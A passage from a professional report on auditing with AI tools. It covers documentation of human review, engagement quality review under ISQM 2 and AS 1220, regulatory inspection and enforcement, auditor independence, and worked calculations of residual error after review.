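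| Prepared | P. Shah, 9 February 2026 |
| Reviewed | M. Evans, 11 February 2026. Read the covenant clause, the September certificate and the waiver, and agreed with the conclusion |

The second entry concerns journals at a retailer that opened an online marketplace in June. The tool runs twice, and the entry includes the first run because it exposed a gap in the data.

| Field | Entry for a ranked sample |
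|---|---|
| Purpose | To select journals for testing the risk that managers override controls |
| Tool | Journal scoring tool, version 5.1, centrally approved. Standard settings and threshold |
| Expected | On 12 January, before the first run, L. Okafor noted that some high-risk journals should come from the marketplace |
| First run | The tool selected 300 of 10,000 journals, none from the marketplace. Okafor found that the client had left out the marketplace ledger |
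| Second run | Okafor added the missing ledger and reconciled all 11,200 journals to the accounts. The tool selected 330, including 26 from the marketplace. Both lists are at J3 |
| Tested | All 330, plus five that only the first run had selected. Seven marketplace journals, totalling £18,400, were in the wrong account, all posted by one new employee. Okafor read that employee's other 41 journals and found two more errors, for £2,100 |
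| Unselected journals | Okafor read a random 60 and found no errors. This is a check for widespread failure of the tool, not evidence that no single fraudulent journal remains |
| Concluded | No sign of management override in the journals tested. Management corrected all nine errors. See J5 for other work on this risk |
| Prepared | L. Okafor, 22 January 2026 |
| Reviewed | D. Reid, 26 January 2026. Compared the selection with the expectations of 12 January and retested ten journals, including all four posted by the finance director |

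Okafor tested the five journals from the first run because the team had already seen the tool flag them. Some audit regulators have told the IAASB that auditors can't "unsee" such results, even if another procedure would be quicker.

A weak entry for either piece of work might read: "AI output reviewed. No issues noted. PS, 9 February 2026."

It gives initials and a date, but an experienced auditor couldn't tell from it what Shah read, what the tool got wrong or why the conclusion is sound. The manager who opened three citations and missed the September breach could honestly have written the same words. In its background to AS 1215, the PCAOB similarly says that proper documentation should support the initials beside a completed step in an audit programme.

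General assurances don't help show human control. A statement such as "The team critically reviewed the output, applied professional scepticism and remained alert to automation bias" could appear in any audit file. ISA 230's application material suggests that specific procedures, such as corroborating what managers said, can show scepticism. Even when a review finds nothing wrong, the entry can state which points the reviewer expected and which documents they read.

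A convincing entry can be false, and a language model can write one in seconds, so firms should have people write the "checked" and "changed" fields themselves. The system log then provides a partial test. If it shows that Shah never opened the September certificate, the entry is doubtful, but a record that Shah opened it wouldn't prove that Shah read it. The ratio of 2.6 is better evidence of reading, because it was in the certificate and not in the draft.

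## Engagement quality review of AI-assisted work

The engagement quality reviewer is usually the first person outside the audit team to rely on these records. By then, a conclusion may have passed from an AI tool to a junior, a manager and the partner, each of whom may have assumed that someone else had checked it.

### What the standards require

The international standard for engagement quality reviews is the IAASB's *International Standard on Quality Management 2* (ISQM 2), which the FRC has adopted with additions. Audits of US public companies follow the PCAOB's *AS 1220*. Under both, the quality reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgements and the conclusions it drew from them, which is a narrower job than checking the whole audit. The partner stays responsible for the audit. ISQM 2 states that the reviewer doesn't have to obtain evidence, although the team may need to obtain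 more to answer the reviewer's questions.

| | ISQM 2 | AS 1220 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | A partner, another person in the firm or an outsider, with enough competence, time and authority. Never a team member | A partner or equivalent if from the firm, or an outsider. Must be competent to lead the audit |
| Former engagement partners | Must wait at least two years | Excluded if they led either of the last two audits, with an exemption for some small firms |
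| Objectivity | Firm policy must deal with discussions that draw the reviewer into the team's decisions | Reviewer should not make decisions for the team or take on its responsibilities |
| Timing | At appropriate points during the audit | No set points, but the work includes planning judgements |
| Documents | Selected papers on significant judgements, the accounts, the audit report, and what the firm communicates about known deficiencies | Papers on a fixed list of subjects, the accounts, the audit report, and the document that summarises significant findings |
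| When to withhold approval | Concerns about a judgement or conclusion remain unresolved | Reviewer knows of a significant deficiency, such as too little evidence |
| Effect | Partner can't date the report | Firm can't let the client use the report |

Some differences between ISQM 2 and AS 1220 matter more when AI has done part of the work. ISQM 2 requires the reviewer to evaluate the partner's basis for deciding that they were sufficiently involved in the audit. This gives the reviewer a good opportunity to ask whether the partner read anything besides the AI's memo. AS 1220 has no matching requirement, but it does require the reviewer to evaluate the team's response to significant risks that the reviewer identifies, even if the team never listed them. ISQM 2 covers missing judgements only in its application material.

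In the UK, the FRC's *ISQM (UK) 2* adds requirements for audits of public interest entities, which include listed companies, banks and insurers. The reviewer must assess whether the partner could reasonably have reached the draft opinion. The application material warns that a simple sign-off or completed checklist is "unlikely to demonstrate a robust appraisal" and suggests considering alternative outcomes.

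A reviewer who has never used the team's AI tool can bring in a specialist as an assistant. In audits of US private companies, the specialist could be the reviewer, because Journal of Accountancy's *Engagement quality reviews* notes that a manager with expertise in the area can qualify. The person who built or certified the tool would be a poor choice for either role because they would be judging their own work. This last point is an inference, since the standard's self-review example concerns people who took part in the audit team's judgements.

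An engagement quality reviewer who gets involved early gives the team time to act on questions, but risks losing objectivity by making the team's decisions. If the reviewer first asks about a tool's threshold in the last week, the team has little time to test more items. Journal of Accountancy's *How to prevent late-stage engagement quality review surprises* warns teams against treating approval as a foregone conclusion at that stage. The PCAOB staff study *Engagement Quality Review* found that reviewers became involved earlier under AS 1220 and found some evidence of better audits, though it couldn't show that the standard caused the improvement. But a reviewer who tells the team in November to set the threshold at 6 can't objectively evaluate that choice in February. The reviewer should instead ask why the team thinks its threshold is right and leave the decision to the team.

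### Neither standard mentions AI

The UK edition of ISQM 2 mentions information technology only as an area of specialist expertise and as software a reviewer might use to record the review. The IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments to the ISQMs, ISAs, and ISRE 2400 (Revised)* (2025) deal with the definitions of listed and public interest entities. The PCAOB's amended AS 1220, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, links the reviewer's competence and independence to QC 1000 but adds nothing about AI. The staff guidance listed with it is from 2010 and 2012.

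The FRC's two AI papers don't mention the engagement quality reviewer either. The nearest reference is in the 2025 guidance, which says a team may choose to document a drafting tool if this would help "a reviewer" understand the work.

Any expectation about AI is therefore an inference from the general duties. A reviewer who has to evaluate the basis for a significant judgement also has to evaluate any part of that basis that an AI tool supplied. If a tool only matched small routine invoices and affected no significant judgement or risk, the reviewer has no particular reason under either standard to examine it.

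### The reviewer's questions

During planning, the reviewer lists the significant judgements they would expect for this client, then asks the partner where AI will affect them. The reviewer needs to know whether the tool will supply facts, select items for testing, propose a conclusion or only improve the wording, so "We use the firm's standard tools" is not a sufficient answer. The reviewer should also ask the central team about known faults in the tools, because ISQM 2 requires reviewers to read what the firm communicates about deficiencies that may affect significant judgements. For example, if the firm's monitoring has shown that the lease tool misreads individually negotiated leases, the reviewer of a hotel group's audit needs to know.

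The reviewer next checks approval by comparing the approved use with what the team did, without repeating the certification tests. Suppose the firm approved a tool for summarising loan agreements, and the team also asked it whether a breach made a loan repayable on demand. Nobody has approved the tool for the second task, even if the version is current and the summary is accurate. The team then needs to show that its conclusion rests on something other than the tool's answer.

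The reviewer then picks one important conclusion and traces it from the client's document, through the AI output, to the decision a person made. The reviewer should make the choice, because the team would offer its best example. Starting from the document can reveal a fact missing from the output. The trace may also show that someone signed off on the output without recording what they considered. One successful trace is little evidence about the other conclusions. If the trace fails, the reviewer has good reason to trace more of them.

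For a ranking tool, the reviewer asks who set the threshold, whether anyone changed it after seeing the length of the list, and why the team is comfortable with the items below the threshold. For a drafted memo, the reviewer asks which documents nobody uploaded. The list from the planning stage helps here because it didn't come from the file. If the reviewer expected a judgement about customer refunds and the file contains none, the team has to explain why.

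Finally, the reviewer asks what the team rejected. Suppose certification found a significant error in 5% of a tool's drafts, and the team accepted all 60 drafts it received without correcting anything. If errors are independent and the client's documents resemble the test documents, the chance that all 60 were free of significant errors is

**0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046**

or less than 5%. The team may have been lucky or had unusually simple documents, but it more probably missed something. The reviewer should put this question to the people who used the tool as well as to the partner, who may never have seen the drafts.

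### When the file shows no sign of AI

These questions are harder to ask if the reviewer doesn't know the team used AI, and the file may not mention a drafting tool. The reviewer may then take the quality of a confidently written four-page memo as a sign that an experienced colleague thought the matter through.

| Possible answer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the team to declare AI use in each significant judgement | Quick, and can explain what the tool contributed | Depends on memory and candour, and the partner may not know |
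| Give the reviewer the central usage log | Doesn't depend on anyone's memory | Shows use but not influence, and misses tools outside the firm's systems |
| Label AI-drafted papers on significant judgements | Visible where the reviewer is reading | A label may stay on after a person has rewritten the paper |
| Look for the evidence behind every important memo, whoever drafted it | Works even if nobody disclosed the tool | Takes longer, and doesn't alert the reviewer to a tool's known faults |

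The last answer should be the default for significant judgements, because the duty to evaluate their basis doesn't depend on who wrote the memo. A firm can add the log with little effort. If it shows that someone ran a drafting tool on the impairment paper but the team has declared no AI use, the reviewer has a specific question to ask. In the UK, the answer may also be recorded in the file, because the FRC requires reviewers of public interest entity audits to record both oral and written information that the partner provides to support significant judgements. AS 1220 has no equivalent requirement.

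### When the reviewer uses AI

Part of a reviewer's job is to notice what is missing from the file, and an AI summary can't show that nobody performed a test unless someone asks about it. The summary may also leave out a doubt that a junior recorded in a single sentence. Reviewers are short of time, so a summary of a file with 900 working papers is tempting despite these limits.

The problem is worse if the audit team's tool and the reviewer's tool use the same model. Suppose the team's tool overlooked ten problems in the client's documents, and the reviewer's tool misses 20% of problems in general. If the two tools' mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer's tool should miss about two of the ten. If they share a model and tend to miss the same things, it might miss eight. The certified miss rate would be 20% in either case, so the firm would have to test the two tools together to see the difference.

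The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests that one model can meaningfully review its own earlier output if the prompt gives it different priorities. That advice is about designing tools, not about engagement quality review, which is meant to be independent. Changing the prompt also doesn't let the model consider a document that neither the engagement team nor the reviewer gave it.

AI can still help a reviewer find contradictions, which ISQM 2's application material encourages reviewers to follow up. A tool could compare every growth rate in the file and find that the team accepted 3% in one working paper and 9% in another. Because AI is prone to sycophancy, "List each assumption and the evidence for it" is a safer prompt than "Does this memo support the conclusion?"

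Both standards require a record of the documents reviewed. A reviewer who has read only an AI summary of a memo hasn't reviewed the memo and shouldn't list it. This too is an inference, but listing the memo would mislead anyone who later relied on the record.

### A refusal over going concern

Suppose the packaging company with the £12 million loan is listed in London. Its September covenant breach raises doubt about going concern, the assumption that the company can stay in business for the foreseeable future. Management has prepared a monthly cash forecast to March 2027. An AI tool reads the forecast, the loan agreement and the bank's January waiver, and drafts the team's going-concern memo.

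The memo is well written. It explains the breach, quotes the waiver correctly and notes that cash reaches its lowest point, £1.9 million, in September 2026. It describes a downside case in which sales fall by 10% and cash remains positive. It concludes that there is no material uncertainty, meaning no doubt serious enough to disclose in the accounts. The manager and the partner have signed it.

On 20 February the quality reviewer asks who tested the forecast. The file contains management's spreadsheet and the memo, in which the tool accurately describes the forecast, but no audit work on the forecast itself. Nobody compared earlier forecasts with actual results, traced the largest expected receipts to contracts or challenged the assumption about when customers will pay. The downside case also came from management's spreadsheet.

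The reviewer then opens the team's paper on customer debts. The forecast assumes that customers will pay in 45 days, but in the last quarter they took 63. With annual sales of £73 million, or £0.2 million a day, the forecast relies on collecting

**(63 − 45) × £0.2 million = £3.6 million**

sooner than recent experience suggests. Without that improvement, the September low point of £1.9 million becomes a shortfall of £1.7 million. The reviewer hasn't obtained any new evidence, only compared two papers already in the file.

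The partner objects that the tool is approved, the reasoning is sound and the manager reviewed the memo. These points may all be true, but they are not evidence about the forecast. When events like a covenant breach cast doubt on a company's future, ISA 570, the binding international standard on going concern, requires auditors to evaluate the data behind such a forecast and the support for its assumptions.

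The reviewer therefore notifies the partner of the concern and refuses to complete the review, so the partner can't date the report. If the partner won't do more work, the reviewer has to tell the appropriate person in the firm that the review can't be completed. Under AS 1220, the missing evidence would be a significant engagement deficiency, and the reviewer couldn't approve the report. A useful record of the refusal might read:

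"On 20 February 2026, I read the going-concern memo, cash forecast and customer debts paper. I found no testing of the forecast. It assumes customers pay in 45 days, but they took 63 last quarter. At 63 days, the lowest balance of £1.9 million would become a shortfall of £1.7 million. I told the partner that the review is not complete."

The reviewer shouldn't rewrite the memo or tell the team what to conclude. The team tests the forecast and finds no support for faster payment. Management revises the forecast and negotiates a £4 million overdraft, and the team confirms the terms directly with the bank. Forecast available funds are now £2.3 million at their lowest point, but the team still has to test the other assumptions and the covenant before deciding whether a material uncertainty remains. The reviewer reads that work as well as the new draft of the memo before completing the review.

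## Preparing for inspection and enforcement

A quality reviewer who finds a gap in the file can delay the report until the team fills the gap. An inspector usually opens the file months later, after the firm has issued its opinion. The team can then explain the work it did, but it can't do work it left out.

### Inspecting the firm and inspecting an audit

The FRC inspects a firm's system of quality management separately from its individual audits. It compares the system with ISQM (UK) 1 and examines the evidence behind the firm's annual evaluation. It doesn't form its own opinion on whether the firm's conclusion is right, but it tells the firm where the evidence falls short. According to the FRC's July 2026 annual review, the latest inspections of the six largest firms covered technology, including how firms identify gaps in their tools, monitor whether staff use them appropriately, and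 provide training and support. That year's inspections of the next six firms did not cover technology.

Inspectors choose audits mainly by the company's importance to the market and the level of risk. They review only part of each file, always covering planning and risk assessment and then picking the areas that matter most to the accounts. The most common choices include revenue and journals, and firms also use ranking tools in these areas. The FRC then grades the audit as good or as requiring limited improvements, improvements, or significant improvements.

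In the US, the PCAOB inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 public-company clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. Its public reports list audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion separately from other breaches. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Accounting Today reported in June that Logothetis had outlined plans to revamp the inspection programme.

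A problem in one file can lead an inspector back to the firm's central records. Suppose an inspector reads a hotel group's leases and finds a break option that both the AI tool and the audit team missed. The inspector would first consider whether the audit team had enough evidence about the lease liability, and could then ask the firm's central team whether it tested the tool on individually negotiated leases. If those tests showed a 40% miss rate and the firm never warned its staff, both the firm and the audit team have failed.

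Neither regulator publishes a standard request list for AI tools, but the existing standards support requests like these:

| Subject | What an inspector can ask the firm | What an inspector can ask the audit team |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approved uses, limits and version history | Which version the team used, and for what task |
| Performance | Test cases, error counts and retests after updates | Why this client's documents resemble the tested ones |
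| Input | Rules on what staff may upload | How the team knew the data were complete |
| Human checks | Training records and results of planted-error tests | What people read, corrected and rejected |
| Ranking | Who set the threshold, and why | The selected items and the work on each |
| Monitoring | Faults that teams reported, and the firm's response | Whether the team reported the faults it found |

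DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, has a similar list for audits under FRC investigation. It expects the FRC to want records of why the audit firm selected the tool, how it tested the tool beforehand, how much the team used it, how people reviewed the output, and why the team considered the results reliable enough. This is the law firm's interpretation of the guidance, not a rule. Audit firms are most likely to lack the last record, because software can generate most of the others automatically but can't record why a person was satisfied.

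Firms shouldn't fill gaps in their records of AI review just before an inspection. The PCAOB has repeatedly punished auditors for adding or backdating working papers ahead of one, and a note about AI review written a year late would be no different. If the team did the work but didn't record it, the honest course is to tell the inspector and put the real date on any later explanation.

### What regulators have found

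The FRC inspected 116 audits in its 2025/26 cycle and judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements. It observed that AI-enabled techniques such as transaction scoring and automated evidence matching were increasingly common, but saw only "limited use of GenAI on audits". None of the findings it reported for the six largest firms concerns human review of AI output.

That is weak evidence that such reviews are working, because all but one of the audits had year-ends between June 2024 and May 2025, before most of the agent launches. In a talk, Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, also pointed to the one-year lag and said that firms first used generative AI mostly for productivity tasks, not audit procedures. The source for these remarks is *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, a summary published by DataSnipper, which sells audit software. If the timetable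 stays the same, findings on December 2026 year-ends won't appear in the annual review until July 2028.

The number of inspections is also small. The FRC plans 15 graded inspections at KPMG in the next cycle, down from 20. Suppose that 5% of a firm's audits contain a serious failure to review AI output. If the FRC chose 15 audits at random, the chance of including at least one of them would be

**1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54**

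so almost half the time inspectors wouldn't open an affected file. The FRC weights its choices towards risk, which may improve the odds, but inspectors who do open an affected file may be looking at a different part of it.

The FRC's closest finding concerns data analytics at EY, though the FRC doesn't say whether the tool used AI. On one audit, the team analysed every transaction in a material revenue stream. The analysis produced material variances between customer debts and cash journals, and the team had too little evidence of how it had tested a significant portion of the journals behind those variances. The FRC classed this as a key finding, its more serious category.

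KPMG's own inspectors reviewed 97 of the firm's engagements in 2025 and found related weaknesses, including in how teams carried out data analytics, tested the data used to identify journals, and supported high-risk entries with evidence. The FRC published these results without verifying them. At BDO, the FRC found too little review and challenge by the Responsible Individual or the quality reviewer on 3 of 14 audits. The FRC didn't link those failures to AI, but inspectors could describe a partner's poor review of an AI-drafted memo in much the same words.

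The FRC made only one clear comment on a firm's use of generative AI, which was to praise PwC for using it to challenge its staff's explanations of why past audits went wrong. The FRC listed this among several good practices that reduce bias.

More direct evidence may come from the FRC's planned thematic review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits. McConnon said it would cover eight firms and begin later in 2026. Firms that want a regulator's view sooner can apply to the FRC's Audit Tech and AI Sandbox. RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* describes it as one of several schemes for testing real uses of AI with regulatory input.

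On 22 October 2026, PCAOB staff in the US published an update on their 2025 inspections, according to the PCAOB's *All Academics Updates*. Those inspections mostly covered audits of 2024 accounts, so they were also too early to show much about AI agents. Regulators in Canada, the Netherlands and Australia also inspect finished audits and face the same delay.

American inspection results improved sharply in 2025, but AI cannot be assumed to be the cause. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the odds of chance alone producing the Big Four's overall improvement were 1 in 14,000. The cause could be better auditing, better technology, a different method of inspection or a softer regulator. The article expresses hope that the PCAOB is studying the question.

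### Who answers for a failure

When the FRC published its guidance in March 2026, Mark Babington, its executive director of regulatory standards, said "it is people – the firms and responsible individuals – who are accountable for audit quality", as Board Agenda reported. The FRC's factsheet ties the firm's responsibility to ISQM (UK) 1 and the partner's to ISA (UK) 220. Both standards are binding, so his statement describes existing law and doesn't create a new offence of misusing AI.

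A regulator therefore doesn't need to prove why the software failed. Suppose the packaging company's accounts had gone out with the £12 million loan wrongly shown as long-term. The FRC could allege that the firm and the Responsible Individual lacked sufficient appropriate evidence, that the partner's direction and review fell short, and that the file didn't support the conclusion. The firm could explain that the tool missed the September certificate, but that wouldn't excuse the error. Careful certification and a genuine attempt at review could still affect how serious the FRC considered the breach, and so the penalty. The FRC can fine or reprimand both firms and individuals, and can bar individuals from audit work.

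McConnon suggested that, within a few years, regulators might expect a very different level of human review from today's. A firm that decides to check less should therefore record its reasons and test results when it makes that decision, because an inspector may later judge a choice that looked sensible in 2026.

US cases follow the same logic under different rules. The PCAOB can charge an engagement partner who supervises the team poorly with breaching AS 1201, and a quality reviewer with breaching AS 1220. In February 2024 it barred and fined both an engagement partner and a quality review partner over failures in one set of audit work, according to the PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates*. The charges did not involve AI, but the case shows that a reviewer who signs off on the work can be punished as well as the engagement partner.

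The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, also allows the board to punish a firm or supervisor for failing to reasonably supervise someone who broke the rules. Supervisors have a defence if the firm had procedures that should have prevented and detected the breach, and they followed those procedures and had no reason to think anyone else was ignoring them. The provision concerns the supervision of people, so if an AI agent makes a mistake, the PCAOB would first have to identify a person who broke a rule, such as an auditor who relied on the agent without checking its work.

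People who don't sign the audit report can also be liable. According to the PCAOB's *All Oversight Updates*, the board strengthened its rule on individuals who contribute to a firm's violations in June 2024. The rule used to require recklessness, but negligence is now enough if the person contributed directly and substantially. In principle, that could include a leader who carelessly released an untested tool to thousands of staff.

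It is hard to predict how often regulators will use these powers. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* (2026) notes that the PCAOB brought fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024. In November 2026, however, the board announced five specialised enforcement units. The FRC has moved to milder responses for less serious breaches. Investigations often take years, so most cases regulators decided in 2026 concern audits from before firms had these tools.

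### Incidents outside the audit

Two of the best-known AI incidents at large accounting firms happened outside audit work. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a consulting report for the government that contained invented references. Early in 2026, KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat in an internal test on AI.

An inspector can learn something from such incidents about a firm's culture, which ISQM 1 covers. The Deloitte report, in particular, reached a client with errors that a check of its references would have found. But neither incident is evidence that an auditor accepted bad AI output or that any set of accounts was wrong. Exam cheating can lead to enforcement even without an audit failure. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after staff widely shared test answers, a case that did not involve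 AI.

### Sharing AI insights with audit clients

A tool that analyses every transaction may produce insights that the client's managers would like to have. On 16 November 2026 the FRC published guidance on when sharing such insights could compromise an auditor's independence. The guidance sets no new requirements (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). It covers both passing insights to a company and giving the company access to technology that generates them.

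The auditor has to be able to tell the company's managers that their figures are wrong, and has to look independent to an informed outsider. The guidance identifies four threats to this. The examples here imagine an auditor whose tool has analysed a retailer's sales and payroll:

- **Self-interest:** the auditor presents the analysis partly to win more work, and becomes reluctant to upset the managers who might buy it.
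- **Self-review:** managers use the auditor's tool to forecast sales, and the auditor later has to test that forecast.
- **Management:** the auditor recommends which shops to close, and so starts to help run the company.
- **Familiarity:** the auditor sends business tips every month, and an outsider begins to see the auditor as one of the management team.

Umesh (2026) writes in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the risk is greater when the work behind an insight isn't part of the audit. Wraight reports that the subject and source of the insight also matter. If an insight comes from new or proprietary technology that the company may lack, the auditor may seem to be demonstrating the product as a "basis for winning future work". This is the reason for the warning to firms not to overhype their AI.

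The guidance still allows auditors to tell a company about problems they find. If the retailer's finance staff can approve their own journals, auditing standards may require the auditor to report this weakness to the board, and reporting it doesn't count as a non-audit service. Auditors also don't have to document a formal assessment of every insight. The distinction between audit and non-audit services matters most for public interest entities, because the FRC's binding Ethical Standard allows their auditors to provide only a short list of non-audit services.

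Promoting a tool can also weaken human control of it. Suppose a partner demonstrates the journal tool to the retailer's finance director, and a senior then discovers that the tool never received the marketplace ledger. The senior has a reason to fix the problem without mentioning it. Firms can reduce this pressure by keeping the audit team out of sales demonstrations and by having teams report tool faults to the central team as well as to the partner.

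### Evidence an inspector can test

A record is more convincing if an inspector could check it and, in principle, prove it wrong. General assurances about scepticism can't be checked in this way. The items below are a suggested minimum to record for AI work that affects an important conclusion.

| Evidence | What the firm says it shows | What would contradict the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval record | The firm tested the tool for this task | The usage log shows a different version or an unapproved task |
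| Test results by document type | The tool was likely to work for this client | The client's documents are of a kind that the tests left out, or the firm failed several tests and kept only the last |
| Reconciliation of the input | The tool received all the data | The inspector finds a ledger or letter that nobody uploaded |
| List of points the auditor expected | The auditor formed an independent view first | The auditor saved the list after opening the draft, or it repeats the draft's headings in order |
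| Unedited draft beside the final paper | A person found and corrected errors | An obvious error in the draft is still in the final paper |
| Work on each flagged item | The team investigated what the tool found | The tool flagged 330 journals and the team tested 290, or the same explanation appears beside dozens of unlike entries |
| Interview with the person who signed | That person understood the work | They can't explain what the tool did or which document settled the question |
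| Quality reviewer's notes | Someone outside the team challenged the judgement | The reviewer approved it before the team had finished the paper |

Apparent contradictions in the records can have innocent explanations. If the log shows that the loan memo was ready at 10:05 and that Shah saved the list of expected points at 10:40, Shah appears to have copied the list from the memo. But Shah may have written the list on paper the day before and typed it up later. A dated photograph of the page would prove this, but Shah's recollection a year later might not. A log also can't show that someone read a printed lease, so auditors should note when they work from paper.

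The most reliable test is the one that depends least on the firm's records. An inspector can read the loan agreement, the four certificates and the bank's letters, and compare them with the final working paper. If the working paper omits the September breach, neither a complete log nor a well-written review note will help the firm.

Firms can run the same test before a regulator does. Someone from another office could take five finished audits, choose one AI-assisted conclusion from each, and try to contradict the team's account using the original documents. Five audits are enough to find out whether the records exist and whether the people who signed can still explain them, though too few to estimate an error rate.

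## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A firm that rechecks finished audits against the original documents will find some errors that got past every safeguard. Testing and review can't eliminate these errors, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. With an AI tool, the firm decides whether it is small enough for staff to use the tool, and the engagement partner decides whether the evidence on a particular audit is good enough to sign the audit report.

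### Two decisions and who makes them

| | The firm's decision | The engagement partner's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May staff use this tool for this purpose? | Is there enough good evidence to sign this report? |
| Who decides | Whoever the firm authorises, usually a central technical or methodology team | The engagement partner |
| Risk to reduce | That the tool makes audits fall short of the standards | Audit risk on one set of accounts |
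| Record | The certification file and an acceptance record, held centrally | The working papers and the partner's conclusion, in the audit file |
| When to revisit it | After an update, a fault or a new use, when the approval expires, and in the annual evaluation | Whenever new evidence arrives before the report date |

Both decisions require risk to be reduced to an "acceptably low" level, but the risks differ. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Quality Management (UK) 1* (2021), a firm's safeguards are deficient if they don't reduce the likelihood of a quality risk occurring to that level. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (ISA 200, 2022), an auditor has reasonable assurance once there is enough appropriate evidence to reduce audit risk to that level. The PCAOB's equivalent standard, AS 1101, refers to an "appropriately low" level, and none of the three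 standards gives a percentage.

A favourable answer to one question doesn't settle the other. In the earlier going-concern example, the firm had approved the tool and the memo was accurate, but nobody had tested the forecast. Conversely, a team that uses an unapproved chatbot to look for break options and then reads every lease in full has broken the firm's policy but still has its evidence.

### Why a form can't replace evidence

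Many organisations use risk-acceptance forms, especially in information security. A manager describes a known weakness, explains why fixing it isn't worthwhile and signs to accept the risk until a set date. This is reasonable if the organisation itself would bear the loss.

Audit risk falls mainly on shareholders and lenders, who never see the form recording the firm's decision to accept it. ISA 200 distinguishes audit risk from the auditor's business risks, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. A firm can choose to take a business risk, for instance by buying a tool that may embarrass it, but it can't accept a shortage of evidence on behalf of shareholders and lenders.

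Under the FRC's standard, auditors may not use professional judgement to justify a decision that the facts or the evidence don't support. Difficulty, time and cost are not in themselves valid reasons to settle for unpersuasive evidence, or to skip a procedure that has no alternative. A belief that the client's managers are honest is not a valid reason either. A note that "the tool missed 8% of cases in testing and the partner accepts this" therefore records a problem but adds no evidence about the client.

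If the evidence is insufficient, the partner can check whether work done under other standards provides what is missing, extend the existing tests, or add new ones. If none of these is practical, the partner has to consider the effect on the report. That could mean a qualified opinion, no opinion, or resignation where the law allows it.

A material misstatement discovered later doesn't by itself prove that the auditor failed to comply with the standard. An outsider should assess the partner's judgement by the facts known up to the date of the report, so the firm has good reason to record what it knew about the tool's weaknesses on that date.

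### How a tool's faults enter the annual evaluation

The firm revisits its own decision in the annual evaluation of its quality management system. In the firms that the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland monitors, the audit compliance principal typically does this evaluation, according to the institute's *ISQM (UK) 1*.

Suppose the lease tool is approved only for standard-form leases, but monitoring shows that nine teams also used it on individually negotiated ones. That is a finding, meaning information that something may be wrong with the system. If the firm determines that its limits on the tool's use were badly designed or didn't work, the finding becomes a deficiency, and the firm has to look for the root cause and assess how severe and pervasive the deficiency is.

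The evaluation can reach one of three conclusions: the system gives reasonable assurance, it does so except for deficiencies that are severe but not pervasive, or it doesn't. A flowchart in the FRC's *Annual evaluation processes ISQM (UK) 1* (2025) shows that a firm can reach the first conclusion even after finding a severe and pervasive deficiency, provided it has corrected the effects and its remedies work. For the lease tool, a reminder to staff would not correct the effects. The firm has to go back to the nine audits, because ISQM (UK) 1 requires it to act when findings suggest that a team omitted required procedures or that a report may be inappropriate.

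Two of the pitfalls the FRC has seen at firms are especially relevant to AI. One is assuming without evidence that mitigating actions are effective. For example, a firm may rely on a person reviewing all output, but it has little evidence that this works if it has never measured what share of errors its reviewers catch. The other is treating a deficiency as pervasive only if it affects all or almost all audits. A fault in a widely used tool may harm only a few dozen audits, but they could be spread across every office and industry.

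### Testing the FRC's case for tolerating more error

The FRC bases the depth of review partly on the residual risk of deficient output. In its 2026 guidance, it calls the goal "appropriate confidence" in the output, and the firm decides how much confidence is appropriate for each use. If the output will serve as audit evidence, the FRC expects the auditor to evaluate not only whether it is reliable but also how much evidence it provides and how good that evidence is.

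The FRC also argues that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of deficient output from an AI procedure if the procedure, when it works properly, would reduce audit risk far more than the alternatives. The expected audit risk must still be lower than it would be with the alternatives.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a manual test of revenue contracts misses 30% of material misstatements. An AI-assisted test would miss 10% if the tool's output were sound, but 90% if it were deficient. If the output is deficient on one audit in five, the overall miss rate is

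**(0.8 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.90) = 0.26**

which is better than the manual test. The two methods break even when the tool fails on one audit in four. A tool with what looks like an alarming failure rate can therefore still improve audits on average.

The logic is sound, but the 26% average combines a miss rate of 10% on four audits in five with a rate of 90% on the fifth. A partner signs one report, and can't offset a bad audit against four good ones at other companies. The average is a fair guide only when nothing distinguishes the clients in advance. If the partner can tell that this client is the fifth, for example because it negotiates every lease individually, the 26% is irrelevant and the team needs a different procedure.

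Doing better than the manual test also isn't enough by itself, because a slightly better test may still leave audit risk too high. And the comparison holds only if the rest of the audit stays the same. A firm that adopts the tool and also drops its tests of sales around the year-end has to compare the whole new audit with the whole old one.

The numbers are also hard to obtain. A firm that relies on the FRC's argument needs to know how often the output is deficient, how many misstatements the procedure would find if the output were perfect, and how many the manual test finds now. Certification can estimate only the first. When the FRC reviewed the six largest UK firms, they had no formal measure of their tools' effect on audit quality.

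### What 1,000 drafted statements look like after review

DataSnipper quotes Ramana McConnon of the FRC as saying that a firm planning a very thorough review can probably tolerate more error from the tool. How much more depends on what the reviewers actually catch.

Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 statements for working papers and 50 are deficient. Reviewers who catch 60% of them leave

**50 × (1 − 0.60) = 20**

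deficient statements. Reviewers who catch 20% leave

**50 × (1 − 0.20) = 40**

or twice as many, even though the tool, its certificate and the sign-offs are the same. To get down to 20 with the weaker reviewers, the firm would have to halve the tool's error rate.

The catch rate is an estimate. In the earlier exercise, reviewers found 26 of 40 planted errors, which is consistent with a true rate of about 48% to 79%. For this tool, that range would leave about 10 to 26 deficient statements.

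Reviewers can also add errors. If the stronger group wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct statements, it creates 19 new mistakes. Its drafts then contain 39 deficient statements, only one fewer than the 40 left by a weaker group that added no errors.

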